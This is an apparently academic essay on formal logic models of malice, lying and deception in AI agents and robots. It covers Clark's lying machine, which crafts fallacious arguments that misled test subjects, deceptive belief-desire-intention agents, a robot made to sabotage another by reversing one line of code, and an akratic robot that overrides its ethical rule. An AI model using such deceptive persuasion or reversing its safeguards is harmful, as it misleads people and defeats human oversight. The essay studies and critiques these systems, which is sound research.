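The sketch is still too broad, because it includes the terror bomber, who also wants the residents to come to harm, as a means. To exclude him, `Wants` has to cover only what an agent wants for its own sake. A programmer can check this in a logic-based agent by deleting formulas. The terror bomber derives his wish for the deaths from a wish to break morale and a belief that the deaths will do it. If the programmer deletes the wish to break morale, the prover can no longer derive the wish for the deaths. The hateful bomber's wish for the deaths remains, because it doesn't depend on another wish. This is the same test as Bentham's question about whether the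 robber would have shot a king with empty pockets.

A malicious intention therefore needs two formulas, one for the intention to harm and one for a wish for that harm which doesn't derive from another wish. Gloating involves the same wish but doesn't require the intention, so a bystander can gloat over a raid he had nothing to do with. The hateful bomber never gets to gloat if someone shoots him down just after he releases the bomb, but his intention was still malicious.

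### What a proof of intent proves

Suppose a theorem prover proves that a pilot intends to kill the residents. If its inference rules are sound, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. But the intention is often itself one of the premises, so the proof only restates what someone entered.

Even in the trolley cases, the intention to save two people came from an obligation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had entered and a rule that turns such obligations into intentions. None of the rules they list turns a desire into an intention. For the hateful bomber's hatred to lead to his raid, a programmer would have to add a rule or enter the intention directly.

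Longer proofs can be more informative. A programmer might enter only that the pilot wants the residents dead, some facts about bombs and factory shifts, and a general rule for adopting plans. The prover might then derive something nobody wrote down, that the pilot intends to attack on Sunday, when everybody is at home. The choice of Sunday comes from the program's reasoning, but the programmer entered the malice as a premise.

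The premises also have to be true of the agent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to use their program to check other systems, including ones not built on logic. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same values and possible actions, except that one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each has to hit a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the car that doesn't like killing dogs complies with double effect, and nobody could tell which one it is by watching them drive.

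Knowing what a system values isn't enough either, because an agent can value something without intending it. Most people would love to win a million dollars, but few intend to. The checking program therefore needs access to a system's intentions and to what it regards as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this is impossible if the system reveals only its inputs and outputs. One could ask it what it intends, but then one has to trust the answer, which would be unwise with a system that might be malicious. (Definitions of intent from causal models try to avoid this dependence on reported intentions.)

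A program that stores its own intentions as formulas is easier to inspect, but the formulas still have to guide what it does. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an axiom makes the agent attempt any basic action that it intends, but in a real machine a programmer has to build that connection. If the code that controls the plane never consults the formula `Intends(pilot, DropBomb)`, the prover can return a valid proof that the pilot intends to drop the bomb without affecting what the plane does.

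## Programs that lie and deceive

A program that only prints sentences might be able to lie, even though it can't bomb anyone. But printing something false isn't enough to make it a liar. A broken thermometer that shows 25°C in a freezing room isn't lying, and neither is a tourist who gives wrong directions to the station because he misremembers the way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives four conditions for lying on the most common definition. The speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement can be true. A man who believes his brother is in the attic but tells the police he is in Paris has lied, even if the brother has in fact gone to Paris. Someone who says something absurd as a joke hasn't lied, because he doesn't intend anyone to believe it. The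 philosopher Thomas Carson thinks people can lie without intending to deceive, but that intention is what matters for a model of malice.

### Five kinds of dishonesty in one sales conversation

Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, translated twelve definitions from the philosophical literature into a logic of belief and intention. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, added other kinds of dishonesty. Their logic has three operators: B for what an agent believes, I for what it intends, and C for what it communicates to another agent. With words in place of the letters, agent `a` lies to agent `b` about `p` if:

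`Tells(a, b, p) ∧ Believes(a, ¬p) ∧ Intends(a, Believes(b, p))`

Suppose a man selling a used car believes its gearbox is about to fail. He tells a customer that the car is reliable, and he intends her to believe it. All three parts of the formula are true of him.

Some liars intend only to make the listener think they believe their own statement. For example, a crime boss who has spotted an undercover FBI agent in his gang might tell the agent that the gang has no informants. The agent knows this is false, but he may conclude that the boss believes it. For such cases, the last part of the formula becomes `Intends(a, Believes(b, Believes(a, p)))`.

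The seller also has a reason for lying. Sakama and colleagues define a *lie with an objective* `q` as follows:

`Intends(a, Believes(b, q)) ∧ ¬Believes(a, Believes(b, q)) ∧ Believes(a, Believes(b, p → q)) ∧ Believes(a, ¬p) ∧ Tells(a, b, p)`

If `q` means that the customer will buy the car, the seller wants her to conclude `q` and thinks she hasn't yet. He also thinks she believes she will buy the car if it is reliable. The formula makes her belief his objective, although he actually wants her money. A program would need another rule that people do what they have concluded they will do.

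The formula doesn't require the speaker to intend that the hearer believe `p`. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he believes that, as long as he concludes that she can't talk.

The customer now asks whether the previous owner had the car serviced every year. The seller has no idea, and says yes. This is *bullshit* in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a statement by someone who has no belief either way:

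`Tells(a, b, p) ∧ ¬Believes(a, p) ∧ ¬Believes(a, ¬p)`

The seller intends her to believe it, which makes it *intentional* bullshit. By contrast, a financial consultant who charges by the hour might recommend shares he knows nothing about and not care whether the client believes they are a good buy.

The seller also says nothing about the gearbox. If `p` is the fact that it is failing, he is *withholding information*:

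`¬Tells(a, b, p) ∧ Believes(a, p) ∧ Intends(a, ¬Believes(b, p))`

Finally, he mentions that the car passed an inspection last week. This is true, but he expects her to infer that the gearbox is sound. Such a *half-truth* needs two sentences, the true one that he says (`p`) and the false one that he wants her to infer (`r`):

`Tells(a, b, p) ∧ Believes(a, p) ∧ Intends(a, Believes(b, p))`

`∧ Believes(a, ¬r) ∧ ¬Tells(a, b, ¬r) ∧ Intends(a, Believes(b, r))`

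`∧ ¬Believes(a, Believes(b, r)) ∧ Believes(a, Believes(b, p → r))`

This remark is consistent with the seller's beliefs, but it is dishonest because of what he believes about her reasoning.

### Lying to oneself

The logic uses possible worlds and has some of their usual side effects, such as every agent constantly telling every other agent all the truths of logic. It also implies that anyone who lies believes he is lying, which rules out liars who are unaware that they are lying, as Edward Hart in BRUTUS apparently was.

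Sakama and colleagues also prove that lying to oneself leads to a contradiction, assuming that people don't intend to stop believing what they believe. But under the same assumption, people can bullshit themselves, which may better describe the self-deceived parents who interested Peck. The father who gives his son the gun may tell himself that it is a sensible present without ever forming a belief about whether it is.

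### When a lie is harmful

None of these formulas refers to harm. A woman who won't tell a burglar where she keeps her jewellery fits the formula for withholding information just as the seller does. The seller may have a duty to mention the gearbox, but Sakama and colleagues admit that their logic can't express obligations. The deontic cognitive event calculus could express that duty. To express malice, a programmer would also need formulas about harm and what the speaker wants.

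Imagine three sellers who say exactly the same things to the customer:

| Seller | What a programmer must add | Her breakdown is |
|---|---|---|
| Wants his commission and would be glad if the car lasted | `Believes(seller, Buys → Harm(customer))` | A side effect |
| Wants her to need repairs at his brother's garage | `Intends(seller, Harm(customer))`, with a wish for the harm that derives from his wish for the repair fee | A means, so his intention is harmful |
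| Hates her and would sell the car at a loss | `Intends(seller, Harm(customer))`, with a wish for the harm that derives from no other wish | An end, so his intention is malicious |

The seller on commission can't be fully cleared of intending harm. He intends the buyer to pay more than the car is worth, and her loss is hard to describe as a side effect of his getting the money, which is the problem of closeness again.

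Sakama and colleagues also rank the kinds of dishonesty, advising agents to prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding information to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, provided that each would achieve the objective. Agents should also keep each lie as small as possible. By this ranking, the hateful seller who relies on a half-truth behaves better than a friend who lies about liking your haircut. But Sakama and colleagues say that the ranking ignores context, and that dishonesty can be morally right.

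Definitions like these can lose their most important parts when they are turned into programs. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes Sakama's version for logic programming, which keeps an agent's knowledge in one set and all its possible lies and bullshit in another. The paper's simplified form of this version defines a lie without any explicit condition about the hearer or the intent to deceive. The definition of betrayal in BRUTUS.1 lost much of its content in the same way.

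Lying also differs from deceiving, because a lie can fail. If the customer doesn't believe the seller, he has lied to her but hasn't deceived her. To define deception, Sakama and colleagues sketch an extra operator for one thing bringing about another. They criticise an earlier definition, by O'Neill, that requires only that the deceiver intends the victim to have a false belief and that the victim has it. Under that definition, the seller could count as deceiving a customer who had already decided that the car was reliable before he spoke.

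### Clark's lying machine

Micah Clark's 2010 doctoral thesis at Rensselaer was about a program that tries to deceive people, which he called the lying machine. *Mendacity and deception* (Clark 2011) describes it as constructing sophisms, arguments that persuade by perverting normal reasoning. Clark's fullest later account is *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord 2024).

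The machine keeps its beliefs about the world apart from its beliefs about what its audience believes. It starts with a goal of the form "persuade the audience of X" and works as follows:

1. It uses correct logic to work out whether X follows from its own beliefs.
2. It works out whether the audience ought to believe X, given what the audience already believes.
3. It uses a psychological theory of human error to predict which arguments for X the audience would accept.
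4. It builds an argument that starts only from things it takes the audience to believe.

The argument may be valid or invalid, and X may be true or false. The machine can even use a fallacy to persuade people of something true.

The psychological theory is Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of *mental models*, according to which people reason by imagining the possibilities in which a sentence is true. *Illusions in Reasoning* (2017) explains that these models usually leave out what is false in each possibility. This saves memory and mostly works, but it leads people into predictable mistakes. A well-known one involves this puzzle about a hand of cards:

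- If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- If there isn't a king in the hand, there is an ace.
- Only one of these two statements is true.

There can't be an ace, though almost everyone concludes that there is one. An "if … then" statement, as logicians read it, is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. One of the two statements is false, and the second part of both is "there is an ace", so there is no ace. In some studies that Clark and Bringsjord cite, every subject got this wrong.

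The machine treats such mistakes as rules of inference. In one of its arguments, the audience is supposed to agree that at least one of two things is true: if Cindy has recovered from COVID-19, she is little threat to others, and if she has had the vaccine, she is little threat to others. Her medical records show that she has recovered, had the vaccine, or both. The machine concludes that she is little threat and doesn't need a mask.

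This argument is invalid, though it sounds fine. If Cindy has recovered but hasn't had the vaccine, and only the vaccine would have made her safe, then both premises are true and she is still a threat. Most readers probably miss this because they imagine each "if … then" as true and forget that one of them may be false.

To choose an argument, the machine searches a network of possible lines of reasoning. Each point in the network is a set of mental models, and each link either combines two sets or identifies that one already contains another. The machine scores each link by the difficulty of the step, which rises, for example, when a person would have to keep more possibilities in mind. It then looks for the route from the audience's beliefs to X with the lowest total score. Clark assumed that people find an argument more credible if it is easier to follow, so this route should also be the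 most convincing. Before printing the argument, the machine selects which steps to state and which to leave for the audience to fill in.

### Testing the machine on people

Clark ran two experiments with short reasoning problems. Mental models theory predicts that people will give the logically correct answer to half of the problems and a wrong answer to the other half.

The first experiment had three groups. Group A solved the problems alone. Groups B and C thought they were grading other people's answers. Group B read handwritten arguments that were bad by the standards of both logic and the theory. Group C read the machine's arguments, which were valid for the ordinary problems and fallacious for the tricky ones. Clark measured how much less accurate each group was on the tricky problems than on the ordinary ones.

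| Group | Drop in accuracy on tricky problems |
|---|---|
| A, no arguments | 22.2 points |
| B, bad handwritten arguments | 32.1 points |
| C, the machine's arguments | 68.3 points |

The difference between group C and each of the other groups was statistically significant. Group C also tended to agree with the arguments, while group B tended to disagree. All three groups were very confident, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

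In the second experiment, the subjects saw two arguments for each problem, one for each possible answer, and had to pick the correct one. For the tricky problems, the machine's fallacious argument appeared next to a valid handwritten one. The subjects still did 54.8 points worse on these problems than on the ordinary ones, and they preferred the machine's arguments for both kinds of problem.

These large effects show that the machine can find arguments that mislead people. However, the valid arguments in the second experiment were designed to go against the way mental models theory says people reason. A good teacher who used Cindy's case as a counterexample might have corrected more of the subjects. Clark also chose problems where the theory predicted a mistake, so the results don't show how often such an opportunity arises in an ordinary dispute. And the subjects only judged finished arguments,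 so the machine never had to respond to their objections.

The MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* lists work by Danry, Pataranutaporn, Groh and Epstein (2025), who found that deceptive explanations from language models, which generate text by predicting the next word, changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The experiments measure persuasion, which doesn't require a model of the listener. A change in someone's beliefs therefore doesn't show on its own whether the source of the explanation had a plan.

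### Agents that deceive other agents

Alison Panisson, Ştefan Sarkadi and their colleagues brought lies, bullshit and deception into agent-oriented programming languages, in which programmers write an agent as a set of beliefs, goals and plans. A chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) describes two belief-desire-intention agents, a Deceiver and its target, the Interrogator. They exchange arguments under the rules of a dialogue game, and each can reason about the other's beliefs, desires and intentions.

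The chapter defines deception as the intention to make a target believe something that the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. An attempt is therefore enough, whereas Sakama and colleagues require success. If the Deceiver sold used cars, its reasoning might go like this (the formulas are an illustration and don't come from the chapter):

1. `Wants(deceiver, Buys(target))`
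2. `Believes(deceiver, Believes(target, Reliable → Buys(target)))`
3. `Believes(deceiver, ¬Reliable)`
4. `Intends(deceiver, Believes(target, Reliable))`, from lines 1 and 2, by a rule for adopting means to an end.
5. `Tells(deceiver, target, Reliable)`

If line 2 had `Economical` in place of `Reliable`, the agent would claim that the car uses little petrol, without anyone having written that lie for it. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* reports experiments in which people also tailored their lies to their audience, even when the audience's beliefs differed from their own.

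Line 3 is more troubling because, although it makes the statement a lie, it plays no part in the derivation. The agent would say the same thing about a car it believed to be reliable. The lying machine is similar, since it builds its argument from the audience's beliefs, not its own. Many human salesmen are probably no different. A programmer could make line 3 affect what the agent says by adding the ranking from Sakama and colleagues, so that the agent lies only when it has no honest way to make the sale.

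Fooling an Interrogator is also a much easier test than Clark's, because the victim is another program. Researchers who design both agents can make sure that the Deceiver's model of its victim is accurate.

### What a model of the listener adds

PARRY accused people of plotting because words in their input matched its stored patterns. An agent like the Deceiver instead chooses its words for their effect on the listener's beliefs, and if a programmer changes what it believes about the listener, its lie changes too. Bratman expects intentions to lead to this kind of problem-solving, so a model of the listener strengthens the case that the program has something that works like an intention to deceive.

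Clark and Bringsjord go further and call the lying machine a *genuine* artificial sophist. They consider language models bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense rather than genuine sophists, because such models process only numbers and contain no explicit beliefs or intentions. Whether explicit formulas matter this much is open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) favors attributing beliefs to a system when they help to predict what it does. On that approach, a stored formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. The paper also says that beliefs are harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals, because what the models seem to believe changes so much with the context.

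The obvious reply is that the designer also supplied the model of the listener. Johnson-Laird discovered the mistakes that the lying machine exploits, and Clark wrote them into it. Clark also decided, partly for convenience, to treat easy arguments as credible. Designers also supplied this model for some agents that learn to play games. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), players on one team hide which side they are on and have to consider what their opponents think they know. The designers had these agents assume that honest players update their beliefs by the rules of probability, although the players don't explicitly do so.

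This reply proves less than it seems to. A con man who learns from a manual how people misread contracts is still a con man, even though somebody else discovered the trick. But his wish to cheat people doesn't come from the manual, whereas the lying machine is given its goal from outside, along with everything else. It also doesn't need to store anything about whether its audience will suffer. It could persuade Cindy's colleagues that she is safe to sit next to without any wish about whether they fall ill.

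## Robots whose ethical rules are reversed or overridden

Unlike Clark's lying machine, a small robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took its effect on others into account. Its builders wanted it to help another player in a game, so about once a second it calculated how well that player was likely to do. After they changed one line of its code, it used the same calculation to make the other player lose.

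### A helper in a guessing game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler who hides a ball under a cup. Her robot, Walter, has X-ray vision and points to the right cup. They staged a simpler version with two 60 cm tall humanoid Nao robots. A blue one played Walter and a red one played the human. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong. Only the blue robot had information about which was which when the red robot set off towards one of them.

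The blue robot could go to either button, point at either button, or do nothing. About once a second, its program went through these steps:

1. It worked out which button the red robot was heading for from its direction of travel.
2. For each of the five actions, it predicted where both robots would end up. If their paths came within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop there to avoid a collision. If the action was pointing, it assumed that the red robot would go where the blue one pointed.
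3. It gave each robot's final position a score.
4. It chose the action with the highest value, provided that the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2.

The score depends on the distance `d`, in metres, between a robot's final position and the wrong button:

`score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))`

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one standing a metre away scores more than 0.999. The line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed determines how the program turns the two robots' scores into a value for the action.

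| Version | Value of an action | Red heads for the correct button | Red heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Red's score | Blue does nothing, and red wins | Blue points at the correct button, and red switches and wins |
| Competitive | Blue's own score | Blue goes to the correct button and blocks red | Blue goes to the correct button, and red loses |
| Aggressive | Minus red's score | Blue points at the wrong button, and red switches and loses | Blue does nothing, and red loses |

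Suppose red is heading for the correct button. Red's predicted score is about 1 if blue does nothing and about 0.08 if blue points at the wrong button. The ethical version of blue chooses the higher score, so it leaves red alone. The aggressive version reverses the sign of each score, and because −0.08 is higher than −1, it points at the wrong button.

The paper shows the robots' paths in three repetitions of each experiment but gives no success rates. Vanderelst and Winfield also programmed the red robot to follow blue's advice. The experiment therefore shows that the altered code works as intended on two real robots, but not that it would fool a person. Anyone who lost twice by following Walter's advice would probably stop trusting it, which would make the program's predictions wrong.

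### Does the aggressive robot intend the loss?

The competitive robot causes harm only as a side effect. Its program predicts that red will lose, but that prediction does not affect which action the robot chooses.

The aggressive robot's program selects an action because of the loss it predicts for red, and the robot gains nothing else. By Bentham's tests, the robot is closer to the man who hated the king than to the man who wanted to rob him. However, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) don't call this malice in the published version of their paper. They write that "true malice" requires high intelligence and is probably found only in humans and great apes.

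An intention is also a commitment, and the aggressive robot has none, because it chooses afresh every second from the same five actions. If red ignored its advice, it would point again, but this persistence doesn't show commitment, since a thermostat also keeps turning the heating back on. Unlike a betrayer, the robot never has to work out the steps of a plan.

Even the aggressive robot's preference for harm has very little content, since the score measures only the distance from a spot on the floor. If the researchers had left the ethical version unchanged but swapped its information about which button was correct, it would have pointed at the wrong button whenever red headed for the correct one, and otherwise done nothing. The aggressive robot behaved the same way, so an observer could not have distinguished it from a misinformed ethical robot.

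A malicious intention combines a preference for harm that doesn't derive from any other preference with a commitment to bringing the harm about. The aggressive robot has a rough equivalent of the preference but lacks the commitment.

### A robot that acts against its own judgement

The aggressive robot also has no beliefs about right and wrong. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) describes an akratic robot, which concludes that an act is wrong and does it anyway. The paper's human example is Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out but keeps ordering highballs. Bringsjord's team think real akrasia requires consciousness, which they believe robots can't have, so they model only an "intellectual" version.

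Their example is a Nao robot called Robert, which has orders to detain enemy robots called sparkbots without harming them. Sparkbots once knocked Robert over and damaged it, which left it with a lasting desire to destroy any sparkbot it can. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), reproduces the eight-condition definition of akrasia.

| Condition | In Robert's case |
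|---|---|
| 1. The agent believes it ought to do a certain act | Hold the prisoner unharmed |
| 2. It desires to do a forbidden act | Destroy the prisoner |
| 3. Doing the forbidden act rules out doing the right one | Robert can't hold a prisoner it has destroyed |
| 4. The agent knows this | Robert knows this |
| 5. When it acts, its desire overrides its belief | Robert intends to destroy the prisoner and doesn't intend to hold it |
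| 6. It does the forbidden act | Robert destroys the prisoner |
| 7. The act results from the desire | Without the desire, Robert would not have done it |
| 8. Later, it believes it ought to have done the right act | Robert believes it should have held the prisoner |

The formal version of condition 7 requires that a prover be able to derive the act from the robot's formulas, but not after the desire is deleted from them. This test is sensible, but it fails if the robot has two motives that are each sufficient for the act. If Robert also wanted to destroy the prisoner to save the battery power needed to guard it, the prover could still derive the act without the desire for revenge, and Robert would not count as akratic.

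Bringsjord and his team call condition 5 "humbling" because they doubt they can capture in logic the surge of emotion that people usually feel when they give in to temptation. In the formal version, "overriding" means only that the robot has one intention and lacks the other.

### What Robert's revenge shows

The demonstration has two sequences. In the first, Robert captures a sparkbot and proves to itself that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, but destroys it anyway. In the second, Robert resists the desire to destroy it because ethical controls built into Robert's operating system regulate its actions.

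The team also explains how a robot could end up like this without anyone planning it. Robert began as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and its handlers later added a module for managing prisoners. The self-defence module causes no trouble on its own, and the handlers had seen a demonstration that the prisoner module was safe. But the definition applies to everything that follows from the robot's stored formulas combined. Presumably the desire to destroy sparkbots comes from one module and the duty to spare prisoners from the other.

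This is a useful warning for engineers who test modules separately, but it is less convincing as a model of revenge. If the self-defence module still classifies a captured sparkbot as a threat, Robert destroys it as a means of protection. The team itself calls this "seemingly vengeful behavior". A model of revenge would need a desire to harm that depends on the past injury and remains when the prisoner no longer poses any danger.

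Some philosophers would also deny that Robert is akratic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, R. M. Hare held, as Socrates did, that nobody can do one thing while fully believing he ought to do another. On this view, if Robert destroys the prisoner, its stored formula about what it ought to do isn't a sincere judgement.

The team wrote the definition in the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has a rule close to Hare's view. Roughly, if an agent has an obligation and believes that it does, it intends to fulfil the obligation. By this rule, Robert intends to hold the prisoner, but condition 5 requires that it doesn't. To avoid a contradiction, Robert must either be mistaken about having the obligation or have lost the intention by the time it acts.

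### Knowing that it is wrong

Robert and the aggressive robot each meet part of Bringsjord's definition of evil. Robert knows that its act is wrong, but nothing in its store represents the harm as good. The aggressive robot gives harm the highest value, which is the closest it comes to regarding harm as good, but it has no belief that harm is wrong. A robot with both Robert's knowledge and the aggressive robot's values would come much closer to satisfying the definition's third clause than E did in its interview.

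Robert's belief doesn't prevent the harm in the first sequence, and deleting the belief would leave the prisoner no worse off. But a safeguard can use it. The RAIR Lab's website describes a robot that reasons that if it had hurt its prisoner, it would have committed an akratic act, and concludes that it must not hurt the prisoner. The aggressive robot can't reason like this because it has no premise about what it ought to do. Someone would have to repair its code from outside, although in this case that only means deleting a minus sign.

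### Is bad conduct good conduct in reverse?

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots inevitably makes it possible to build unethical ones. This seems right, since a robot has to predict what will happen to people and know what they want in order to help them, and the same knowledge is useful for hurting them. It might also seem that a programmer could turn a formal account of good conduct into one of bad conduct just by inserting a "not".

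The result depends on where the "not" goes. Take the rule `Ought(¬Harm)`:

- `¬Ought(¬Harm)` removes the ban on harm. A robot with this rule would still need some other reason to hurt anyone. The competitive robot is similar, since it harms red only when red is in its way.
- `Ought(Harm)` makes harm a duty. A robot that followed this rule would intend harm, but it might be as indifferent to its victims as an official who signs whatever his superiors send him. Its intention would be harmful without being malicious.

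One condition of the doctrine of double effect rules out intending bad effects, and reversing it has a similar result. An agent that violates this condition intends at least one bad effect, but may want that effect either for its own sake or as a means.

A harder case comes from the slides by Bringsjord and Giancola, which place actions on a seven-category scale from "deviltry" to "heroic", with morally neutral acts in the middle. In one example, a robot dives to save someone. It knows that diving has a payoff above a threshold, that not diving has a payoff below it, and that it has no obligation to dive. From this, the prover derives that the robot intends to dive.

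If the two payoffs are swapped, the robot does something that nobody required of it and that has a bad result. This looks like spite if the payoff measures what happens to other people, and like self-sabotage if it measures what happens to the robot. The reversed formula is therefore an account of deviltry only if someone specifies whose payoff it is.

Some bad conduct doesn't involve a reversed rule. Robert has the right rule and breaks it, and a careless robot might never check whether a rule applies. Much of the vocabulary for describing these failures comes from a formal account of good conduct, but malice also requires a preference for harm. The aggressive robot has that preference because its designers reversed its values, and reversing its duties would not have been enough.

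### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord had a lot of faith in the ethical safeguards he wanted for E, and told Scientific American that "E will be controlled".

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) had already proposed, in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, that a robot should perform an action only if there is a proof that the action is permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. If the prover can't settle the matter, the robot stops and consults them. This is stricter than the first condition in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, which allows the action if the prover runs out of time.

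Their example is a hospital with two robots. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. There are four possible codes:

| Code | What it requires |
|---|---|
| J | Robot 1 ends life support |
| J* | The same, and robot 2 delays the drug to save money |
| O | Robot 2 doesn't delay the drug |
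| O* | The same, and robot 1 keeps the life support on |

For each code, the prover tries to show that both patients will get proper care. It succeeds only for O*. Code O contains nothing harmful, but it omits robot 1, so it doesn't guarantee that the first patient will live.

The proof assumes that the robots fulfil their most binding obligations, and Robert's case shows why that assumption is risky. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call ethical control "dangerously brittle" if it is outside the operating system. In their design, every command passes through an ethical layer before it reaches the robot's motors. Ideally, this layer would also check new modules before installation, which might have revealed the conflict between Robert's two modules.

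### Objections to the safeguard

The method works equally well for a bad ethical code. Anyone who could replace O* with J* would have a robot that ends life support and can prove it is permitted to do so. Bringsjord and his co-authors write only that human overseers will "(hopefully!)" have chosen O*.

In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Alan Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and suggested that robots could confirm their ethical rules with a secure server. By Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he had changed his mind. He worried about dishonest manufacturers and about users who adjust a robot's ethical settings, but most of all about hackers, who might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. He argued that explicit ethics makes robots uniquely vulnerable because a few rules then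 govern their behaviour.

The word "uniquely" seems too strong. A driverless car without ethical rules still has code for avoiding pedestrians, and a hacker could reverse that too. Winfield is right that a single line of code is an easy target, but this is partly because of his and Vanderelst's design, in which one number determines everything the robot does. If a robot had many rules, a hacker who reversed one of them might only make the robot stop and ask for help.

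A correct proof can also start from false premises. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* objects that systems of this kind assume the robot already has the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. A robot that misidentifies a white flag as a weapon in its camera images could prove that it may shoot. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) address a related problem in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, where an agent must make an ethical decision based on conflicting reports from others. Their method would help if a second robot recognized the flag, but not if every robot made the same mistake.

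Bringsjord and his co-authors raise another difficulty themselves. It comes from a paradox by Roderick Chisholm about people who neglect their duties. Suppose a surgeon ought to operate, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient beforehand. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact, he doesn't operate:

1. `Ought(Operate)`
2. `Ought(Operate → Tell)`
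3. `¬Operate → Ought(¬Tell)`
4. `¬Operate`

In standard deontic logic, a simple logic of obligation, lines 1 and 2 imply `Ought(Tell)`, and lines 3 and 4 imply `Ought(¬Tell)`. These conclusions contradict each other in this logic. Since everything follows from a contradiction, a robot using it could prove that any action was permissible, and the safeguard would fail just when a person had behaved badly. In 2006, the group was adapting other logics that handle such cases.

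Waiting for a proof can be harmful too. Winfield and two colleagues built a robot with very simple ethics that had to choose which of two humans to save. It sometimes hesitated until it was too late to save either. The RAIR Lab responded with a simulated robot that has one health pack for two injured soldiers. The robot recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose.

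A code that permits giving people what they want could let E give the boy the gun unless the program also had the facts about his brother. If the safeguard did work, E might still plan to harm the boy but never act. The second clause of Bringsjord's definition requires an evil person to have tried, so whether a controlled E would still be evil depends on whether a blocked attempt counts. It probably should, since a burglar who finds the door locked has still tried to break in.

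## Testing for intent without relying on the programmer's labels

Searching a logic-based agent's store for formulas that begin with `Intends` is the simplest way to find out what it intends, but it can give the wrong answer. The code that flies a plane may never consult the formula `Intends(pilot, DropBomb)`, and a program without any such formula can still persistently try to hurt someone. This is a problem for the claim by Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, that it is easy to tell what such agents intend because one can read their intentions off the code.

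Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that belief-desire-intention logics usually treat intention as primitive and don't combine easily with learning from data. They derive an agent's intentions from what it would choose if circumstances were different. Bentham's question about the robber also considers different circumstances, since the robber would have had no reason to shoot a king with empty pockets.

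### Two victims at one table

Ward and his co-authors started from a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) begins with the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200. Louis would not plant the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

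Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. If either Rufus or Sibella were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. (This assumes his risk of jail is below one in four, since he would otherwise expect to lose at least 50.) The simple idea then implies that he intends neither death, which is absurd.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of outcomes, with no unnecessary ones, that would leave Louis no reason to plant the bomb if they were guaranteed. In the first case, guaranteeing both deaths would stop him, but guaranteeing Rufus's alone is enough, so he doesn't intend Sibella's. In the second case, the set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

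What an agent counts as intending can depend on which alternatives we compare its action with. Suppose a man can save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, but compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives and suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice.

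The verdict also depends on how the modeller divides up events. In one trolley case, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. The person who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but he intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-variable model is right for someone who can't imagine the man surviving. This is the problem of closeness again, and the modeller has to resolve it because the mathematics doesn't.

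### From variables to outcomes

So far the definition identifies only what an agent wants to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung wants to affect whether her patient lives, but if he dies during the operation, she didn't intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends the result it likes best among those it considers possible.

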